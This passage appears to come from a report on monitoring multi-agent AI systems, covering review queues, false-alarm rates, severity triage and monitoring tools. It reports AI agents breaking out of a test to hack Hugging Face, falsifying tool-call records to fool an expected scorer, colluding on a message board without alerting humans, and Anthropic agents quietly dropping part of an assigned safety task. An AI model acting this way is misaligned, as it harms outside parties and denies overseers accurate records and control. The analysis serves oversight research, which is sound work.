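
The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything in its first message on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a "secretary" to summarise the discussion helped much less, reaching 24% and 71%, because it could only summarise what someone had already mentioned. They did better with a short protocol in which each agent stated one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summed up the evidence before voting. Accuracy reached between 73%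 and 80% on three models, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

Appointing a dissenter was less dependable. On the three tasks Li and colleagues used to test this, having one contrarian among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Newer models show the same weakness, with one partial exception. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the shared facts had misled most groups. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* cites this as early evidence that senior agents may fail in their role, but the agents in these groups were equals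 who voted. Anthropic tried a hierarchy only in a separate experiment, in which swarms of agents built a fantasy game. Making one agent chief executive did little to improve the games, which were bad in every version.

Anthropic points out that supervisors need to be more sceptical of a single source in the experiment with the lying scout, but more trusting of one in a hidden profile. Making them more sceptical in general would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

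### Which facts to keep for the decision maker

A supervisor with little space might try to protect facts that only one agent reported by passing on the least-reported facts first. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* on 60 invented decisions, such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. Each decision had five facts supporting the best option, three true but misleading facts favouring a rival, and four irrelevant facts. They varied which facts all four agents held and which only one held, then gave a shortened set of notes to a model that made the decision.

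Keeping the rarest facts led two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to the right choice at least 90% of the time when the supporting facts were rare and the misleading ones widely shared. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 40% when the misleading facts were rare and the supporting ones widely shared. Averaged over all arrangements, keeping the rarest facts did no better than keeping facts at random (64.0% compared with 64.5% for Qwen). A senior agent can't tell from a report's rarity alone whether it is a true warning or a mistake.

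Keeping the facts relevant to the decision worked better on average, at 73% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. But this rule also keeps misleading facts, because they are relevant too. In the classic hidden profile, where the misleading facts were the shared ones, it did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts, and even a perfect relevance filter did not eliminate the difference. The results depended on whether the notes preserved the overall balance of evidence between the options.

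The model that read the notes introduced a further error. Each line began with the names of the agents who had stated the fact, and the model gave more weight to facts with more names. But four names were no stronger evidence than one, because Imel and colleagues had given the shared facts to all four agents. Removing the names raised accuracy in the classic hidden profile by 13 to 24 points, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rising from 73% to 97%. When the widely shared facts were the helpful ones, however, Qwen did 11 points worse without the names.

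All of this assumes that the agents state their facts. When Imel and colleagues let agents discuss HiddenBench tasks freely, DeepSeek's agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, as measured by a text search. On all three models tested, a decision maker who read the whole transcript did worse than one who received no notes (22% to 34% correct, compared with 34% to 37%). Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised the accuracy of decisions made from the transcript by 31 percentage points for Llama but made no detectable difference for Qwen.

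## Too many alarms for the people at the top

Suppose every supervisor handles the report about the borrowed password well, and the human team receives a clear warning with the agent's name and the relevant log lines. The team's queue also contains warnings about agents that did nothing wrong, and these usually far outnumber the real ones. Whether anyone acts on the real warning depends on how many warnings the team can examine and in what order.

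### Why most flags are false

Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,000 agents once a day, and one of them has misused a password. The monitor flags guilty agents 90% of the time and harmless ones 1% of the time. On average it flags 0.9 guilty agents and 9.99 harmless ones a day, or about 11 in all, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

With a base rate b, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

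share of flags that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

A perfect hit rate would raise the share of flags that are real problems only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the hit rate because, when problems are rare, nearly all flags come from the harmless majority. The base-rate fallacy is judging a flag by the monitor's accuracy while ignoring how rare problems are. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

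The share is even lower in the earlier example of a monitor that checks single actions, where 16 of about 2,016 flags, or 0.8%, are real.

The flags are still useful because they narrow 1,000 agents down to 11. But a reviewer who closed every flag without reading it would be right 92% of the time, and that experience would soon suggest that flags don't matter.

### What a full queue does

A team that can properly examine ten cases a day can almost keep up with 11 flags. But the monitor misses one guilty agent in ten, so someone may want to lower its threshold. The table shows the effect of doing so if harmless agents' scores are normally distributed and guilty agents score 3.6 standard deviations higher on average, which fits the rates above. In the table, the team examines ten flags a day, chosen at random if there are more, and recognises every real problem among them.

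| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real | Share of problems the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3% | 4 | 22% | 80% |
| 90% | 1% | 11 | 8% | 83% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 26 | 4% | 37% |
| 99% | 10% | 101 | 1% | 10% |

At a 99% hit rate, the monitor flags nearly every guilty agent, but the team finds only one in ten because it drops 91 of the 101 flags unread.

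The team could instead keep every flag and work through them in order. At a hit rate of 95%, the queue would grow by about 16 cases a day. After 20 working days, more than 300 cases would be waiting, and the team would reach a new flag about six weeks after the event.

Reviewers could instead skim the flagged cases. To find as many problems with 101 flags as with 11, they would have to recognise five out of six real problems while spending about a tenth as long on each case.

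A flag can also fail because the response to it is missing or ineffective. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any that succeeded because of a flag.

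### Setting the threshold from the review budget

A company can avoid a full queue by starting from the number of cases its team can examine. With N agents and a budget of R reviews a day, the threshold should satisfy

N × (bh + (1 − b)f) = R.

Because b is tiny, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly R/N, or 1% for ten reviews and 1,000 agents. Under the table's assumptions, the threshold that produces exactly ten flags has a hit rate of 89%, and the team finds every problem that is flagged. Reviewing the ten highest scores each day has the same effect. If missing 11% of problems is unacceptable, lowering the threshold won't help unless the company also adds reviewers or improves the monitor. With the same monitor, finding 95% of problems would take 26 reviews a day.

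The company might prefer to keep all the flags and give reviewers less detail on each case. To read 100 cases in the time it takes to read ten, reviewers would need texts a tenth as long. At that length, an unauthorised login may look the same as a routine one, and going back to the record to tell them apart uses up the time the shorter text saved.

Replacing scores with broad labels also makes the team miss more problems. Suppose the monitor marks the four most suspicious agents "high" and the next 97 "medium". After reading the "high" cases, the team has about six reviews left and must choose among the "medium" cases at random. It then finds 81% of problems, compared with 89% when it can see the scores.

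Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, encountered this problem with real systems. They work mainly at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to find out from a patient's record whether the patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The plan was to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. If a share c of answers passes without review and is right with probability a, and reviewers are right with probability r, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

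ca + (1 − c)r.

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, with a target of 76% reliability, and tested it on the other half. On its own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the development cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Yet to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%. The formula implies that Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right about 84% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 78%, which suggests that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

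The available thresholds may explain part of the difference, because both systems ended up well above the target (at 86% and 83%). Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the selection requirement. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its own answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 did, but it needed review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across many targets.

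### Errors that the routing score hides

An agent's confidence is a poor way to find its confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many of these errors reach a reviewer. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions on company filings, such as how much a figure had changed between two years. Wang counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Depending on the model, between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

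Wang then simulated reviewers who could check only the most suspicious 20% of answers. One score for choosing those answers came from asking the model whether its answer was correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict errors from the numbers inside the model as it writes.

| Model | All errors caught, self-assessment | All errors caught, probe | Confident errors caught, self-assessment | Confident errors caught, probe |
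|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Checking a random 20% of answers would catch about 20% of each kind of error. By comparison, self-assessment looks useful for errors in general, but it is much worse than chance at catching Llama's confident errors because reviewers use up their time on hesitant answers. A score that combined self-assessment with the probabilities of the generated words did little better, catching between 11% and 25% of confident errors.

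A company that used such a score could easily miss the weakness. Its reviewers would find plenty of errors in the cases they received and conclude that the routing worked, while the confident errors went unexamined. The company would find those errors only by checking cases the score had cleared, such as a random sample of them.

The probe is a partial remedy at best, since it still let at least 60% of confident errors through. Building one requires access to the model's internals, which a company usually lacks if it uses the model through another firm's service. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also did clearly worse on another set.

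Among confident answers, the probe ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one between 70% and 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of that success may have little to do with what the model knows. In a pilot test on all answers, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen reached 63% just from surface features of the text.

Wang tested small models on numerical questions and didn't study misconduct. But the agent that borrowed a password finished its task without difficulty, so it had no reason to express doubt. A supervisor that escalates only hesitant reports would probably not escalate that agent's report.

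### What people do with the cases they receive

All these calculations depend on how good the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they received, but didn't measure the actual rate. GPT-5.4's arrangement would miss its target if clinicians resolved fewer than about 81%.

Direct evidence on people who check agents' work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that developers mostly review the work after the agent has finished and do little monitoring in real time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reviews work by having 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed.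 The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing by asking reviewers how sure they were.

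Most participants checked the code, but many checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but a check aimed at a specific requirement produced evidence of the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

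Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that reviewers find more defects when they take longer, but it is still a concern for teams that skim when their queue is full.

Practice or feedback may have helped. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their first results. They fixed 12 of 24 right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That comparison includes just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. In a queue where 92% of flags are false, a real problem would nearly always follow a false alarm.

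A review team might do better or worse than the study's participants. No one had told the participants that a particular piece of code was suspicious, whereas a flag gives a reviewer a reason to look closely. But four of their six tasks contained a defect, so they had far more reason for suspicion than a reviewer whose last ten flags were all false. The tasks were also short and the stakes low. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

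### When agents sort the alarms

Companies already have large teams that sort alerts about their computer networks. Most of these alerts are harmless. For example, a rule may correctly detect a login that looks unusual but is normal for that company. In the first round of triage, an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents could take over this round.

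Researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding logs before deciding. The researchers compared five common agent designs, including ones that searched step by step, reviewed their own decision, or took a majority vote over several investigations. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

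The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, though it can also mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. When an investigation's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. In one design, letting the agent review its own decisions corrected 16 wrong ones but overturned 79 correct ones. The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again.

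Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it in a separate context, and a third decides between them and demands stronger evidence to close an alert. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, so the system is about as accurate as the monitor that flagged 11 agents a day. In the test, about 95% of the alerts it escalated were real, because 18% of all alerts came from the attack. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8% of escalations would be real at the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. The new design misses far fewer attacks, but analysts would still see mostly false alarms in a network where attacks are rare.

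The test also contained little variety. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. But it would have missed both alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights, arguably the most serious step, so a high overall hit rate is weak evidence of how well a system catches rare kinds of attack.

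### How ranking by severity can bury a new problem

Ranking flags only by how likely they are to be real would put a probable typing error ahead of a possible data theft. Suppose the typing error has a 50% chance of being real and would cost $1,000, while the data theft has a 2% chance and would cost $1 million. The expected losses are $500 and $20,000, so the data theft flag should come first, even though it is probably false.

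Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted a method that aerospace and medical-device engineers use to rank possible failures. Their system first assigns each finding to a class of failure. It then assesses how severe the consequences would be, how probable the failure is, and how much of the system it exposes to harm. The severity level determines who responds:

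| Severity | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process can no longer be trusted | Stop automatic processing and escalate at once |
| Critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | Results are worse but usable | People check a sample from time to time |
| Negligible | Hardly any effect | Software handles it, or it waits |

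The test covered 220 runs of an early-stage system for auditing financial documents. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, which cut the number of cases for review by a factor of 43. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones because of faults in how the system's parts fitted together. The test therefore shows that severity rules can shorten the review queue, but gives no evidence that the important cases still reach reviewers.

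The system can underrate a new kind of problem from the first step, because it has to classify a finding before judging its severity. If nobody has defined a class for agents that borrow passwords, the system may file the login under "configuration issue", which the rules rate as marginal. The problem's probability looks low because no one has recorded such a case, and its exposure looks small because it involves one agent.

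If three ratings from 1 to 5 are multiplied together, the login might score 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, while a common delay in delivering reports scores 2 × 5 × 4 = 40. Even with the highest severity, the login would score only 5. A rule that sends every critical finding to a person, whatever its probability, helps with a rare problem only if it has been classified correctly. No experiment here measured how often misclassification causes such a problem to be missed, but the risk follows from classifying cases before ranking them.

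The login would be more likely to get reviewed if findings that fit nowhere else had a separate class with its own share of the review budget. In the example with ten reviews a day, reserving two for such findings would only slightly lower the share of familiar problems the team finds, from about 89% to 88%, because the two lowest-ranked flags are rarely real. The monitor would still have to be able to label the login as fitting no known class, which a classifier that must always choose a known class can't do.

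## Warnings that did not lead to action: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI listed what its staff and monitoring tools had detected in the roughly six weeks before the break-in. The warnings went from tools to staff on duty, and only some reached management. The case shows what people did with real warnings about agents, but it can't show how much information language models lose when they summarise one another's reports, because this chain contained no AI supervisors.

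### Six weeks of signals

OpenAI runs its agents in closed environments with limited internet access and gives them a shared server for installing software. In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on this server. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | What followed | Failure |
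|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents leave each other notes on the server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Other agents reply | Not seen |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | Leaders still don't know about the board in early July | Seen but not passed on |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | A monitoring tool, then responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advise that the test can continue | Seen and judged minor |
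| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic | A monitoring tool, then responders, who find that agents have taken control of the server | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes tests on 7 July | Board seen but not passed on |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces the break-in on 16 July | Not seen by OpenAI |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to the server make unusual requests | A monitoring tool, then responders | Responders begin stopping the tests within six hours | None, but the break-in is over |

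Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour in July, but their assignment did not cover OpenAI's response.

### What the leaders did not know

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed, or that communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team saw the board in late May, and responders identified it on 27 June. OpenAI does not explain whether these people left the board out of their reports or mentioned it without making its importance clear.

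A better summary would probably have helped most at this point. After the server failed, OpenAI fixed the security flaws its responders had found and told the server software's maker about the main one. A report could have added that agents in separate runs were using the server to work together, and that a team had seen this in May. Repairing the server could not be expected to solve this second problem. The leaders might have restarted the tests anyway, but they would have had a reason to watch for a new message board. By 8 July, the day after tests resumed, agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

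### The decision of 27 June

The responders who handled the alert of 27 June already knew about the message board, so a clearer account of that alert would have added little. But they may not have known that a team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier, or that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before the alert. Responders apparently discovered the administrator access only on 5 July. A summary that combined these facts with the alert might have changed the decision.

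"Judged minor" is an interpretation. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised against stopping the test but does not give their reasons. They may have thought the activity was serious but contained, or normal for agents whose task was to exploit software flaws.

The form of the alerts may also have hidden what they had in common. They concerned network scanning, a failed server and unusual account requests, all of which are familiar to a security team. None of the alerts described agents cooperating without permission. OpenAI now acknowledges that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its usual safety or security categories.

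OpenAI now expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff who responded on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would presumably have paused the test, even with no better information.

### Records that nobody was checking

OpenAI's timeline contains no internal alert between 7 July, the date of the restart, and 19 July, although many agents described the attack openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI had programs that searched such reasoning for misconduct, but had used them mainly on internal coding work rather than research tests. There were apparently no reports on these agents' reasoning, so better summaries would not have changed this.

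OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It gives no test results or false-alarm rate, and it revised the system after learning what the agents had done. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since people received the 27 June alert and the test continued.

Other companies can also fail to notice such problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

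When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't suspect its own agents. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies recognised that they were investigating the same incident only when they compared their evidence.

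### OpenAI's verdict and its critics

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, because an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

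The Next Web writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team knew, but OpenAI's account suggests that the people who could have coordinated a response did not know enough to do so. The critics are still right that the company had important information weeks in advance and didn't stop the tests.

It is harder to judge whether the staff on duty made an unreasonable decision, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many other alerts they handled between May and July, or how many similar ones were harmless. When most alerts are false, a real one is much harder to recognise at the time than in hindsight. The table has the same hindsight bias, because it includes only signals that later proved important.

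Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. The EU already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and that the model behind most of this attack was for internal research only.

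### Six days to investigate 1,300 records

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators received about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each record were only 1 million tokens long, three people reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need more than seven years to read them all.

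OpenAI first supplied about 285 records found by searching for known steps of the attack. It later added a broader set of 1,196, some of them duplicates, which it found by searching for agents that had used the main board. To check what these searches had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check could not measure communication outside the board, although other searches suggested there was little of it.

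Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often by managing several layers of subagents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators were therefore at the top of a hierarchy of AI agents too, and they had some of the usual problems. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

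The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis. This was especially awkward because the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. Wijk and colleagues expect that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they caught, but they think the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help.

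### When the record itself is false

Going back to a record helps only if it is accurate. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records (about 7%), agents had falsified a tool call, so the record did not show what had happened. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board. More skilful falsifications would also be harder to find. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their records for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

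OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in the records OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to alter existing records, none of which the investigators saw succeed. The two accounts do not establish whether either explanation is correct.

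The agents did not disguise their reasoning, and the record showed the steps they took to set up a falsification. A supervisor who read the whole record could therefore have found the deception, but one who checked only the tool results might have accepted them.

### Why no agent alerted a human

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the records for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents raised an alarm. The search may have missed others, but agents seem to have considered alerting a human very rarely.

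Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority. One agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

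An objection could change what an agent did, but agents sent their objections to other agents, not to people. Even with better summaries, OpenAI's staff could not have passed on a warning, because no agent had sent them one. A direct channel to humans might have prompted a few warnings, though nobody tested this.

### A concern in a shared notebook

At Anthropic, agents wrote down a concern that people discovered only three days later. The company described the case in a risk report, which came out on 14 August 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The following details come second-hand from a blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*.

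Several Claude agents were working on a safety experiment in which they had to produce training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook, while the researchers mostly followed their progress through automated scores, the finished datasets and summaries. One agent became uneasy about designing data to get past safety monitors. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to refine existing methods and stop looking for new ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same.

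The agents had abandoned part of the task, but the scores continued to look normal because they measured only the quality of the datasets. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the decision, which the agents had not hidden.

Better summaries could have changed the outcome in this case, unlike in the unmonitored attack on Hugging Face. The researchers were already reading summaries, so they might have learned of the decision on the first day if each summary had stated whether any agent had declined or changed part of its assignment. That would still depend on agents reporting such decisions honestly. According to the blog post, the problem would be much harder to find if agents stopped writing their reasons in shared notes.

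## Ways to keep the evidence within reach of the top

In the Hugging Face attack and in the experiment at Anthropic, agents had written down what they were doing, but no report led anyone to those records in time. A report can't contain the whole record, but a company can make it easier to get from the report to the record. It can require summaries to cite their sources and warnings to cite particular lines of the log, and it can forbid supervisors to shorten certain facts. These measures all depend on the writer noticing something worth reporting, so a company may also want to read some records at random and let urgent warnings go straight to the top.

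### Summaries that cite their sources

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't tell the two apart. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a system that Anthropic had built for such cases. It works in four steps:

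1. A language model summarises each interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, and notes what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down the kinds of activity, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
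3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The level determines which cases people review.
4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts.

The second step can reveal a click farm. If 300 summaries from one account each mention a click on an advertisement, they form a pattern, even though none describes a violation. The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

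The way the system groups the summaries determines which patterns are visible. If 20 agents working for different users each copied a file to an unusual folder, every usage summary would show only one instance of this. Anthropic uses a separate system, Clio, to look for patterns across many users.

Harm can also be spread over several steps of one task. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on 3,000 cases in which neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful, but the combination is. Agents widely carried out harms that they refused when the instruction stated them outright. *SEAM* did not test monitors, but a summariser would probably have trouble with the same cases, because it would have to keep details that look harmless until they are seen with another screen.

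Anthropic's staff checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interaction summaries against the original text. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm, counting summaries with minor deficiencies as good enough. Anthropic was rating its own model, and that model is now old.

Usage summaries were harder to validate because they contain broader inferences. To confirm that an account mostly tests web pages, someone might have to read hundreds of interactions. Anthropic therefore checked these summaries while using them, in the fourth step. Sumers and colleagues call the summaries highly reliable but give no percentage. Reviewers opened the prompts only when a usage summary looked suspicious, so they could discover false alarms but not violations that a harmless-looking summary had left out.

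A completeness rate of 98% is enough to detect a click farm, because the pattern is still visible if six of 300 summaries are deficient. A single unauthorised login is much more likely to be lost. Even if the interaction summary mentions it, the usage summary has to describe 300 interactions and can single out only a few. Citations don't help with this, because a summary cites evidence only for what it includes.

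Researchers outside Anthropic also tried two-stage summaries in 2025, on agents that carried out harmful tasks on a computer. The summaries helped monitors recognise more of these tasks, especially when the monitor was a stronger model, but detection remained too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Both sets of results are early, and current models may do considerably better.

The method takes a lot of computation because a model has to read everything once. In the company with 1,000 agents, the summarisers would read 100 million tokens a day. But each interaction summary draws on the full record, which avoids some of the damage from summarising summaries. The originals also stay available, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the originals. However, a citation may lead a reviewer to an interaction of 100,000 tokens, which would take five hours to read, so citing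 the relevant passage would be far more useful.

### Warnings tied to particular lines of the log

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that produces such citations. It reads a coding agent's log and picks out the decision that the user most needs to check. Suppose an agent, while cleaning up after a session, deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor's report describes the deletion, its effect and what the user has to decide. It also cites one or two log passages by identifier as evidence, and labels the decision as either something the user must know about or something merely worth mentioning.

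Before the monitor reads the record, an ordinary program prepares it without using a language model:

- It divides the log into units, each of which is either a paragraph written by the agent or a tool call with its result. Every unit keeps its original wording, its position and an identifier.
- It groups the units into behaviours, which connect what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent replied.
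- It arranges related behaviours by task and adds links between the tasks.

The result is called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. The program copies text without rewriting it, so it can't turn a clear sentence into a vague one. This step should take little compute, but a monitor still has to read the prepared record, and a person has to check the cited passages.

To test the method, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which contains three sets of 100 cases. For one set, they deleted 484 requirements from descriptions of software projects, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the descriptions no longer covered. For another, they changed five behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests didn't catch. The third set, which is closest to everyday oversight, consists of real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done.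 The monitor read each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to.

On the real sessions, monitors that read the raw log cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. With the prepared log, the range was 37% to 61%, and all eight models improved. The gains were often larger on the altered programs, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1.

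Across three models, the average share of real sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of the logs to 42% in the longest third. Preparing the log raised the share in the longest third to 53%. The median log in that third had about 86,000 tokens, a little less than one agent's daily output in the example with 1,000 agents.

The monitors' instructions had stated that every session contained an important decision. A monitor in real use wouldn't have this information, so Sun and colleagues ran another test with 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't.

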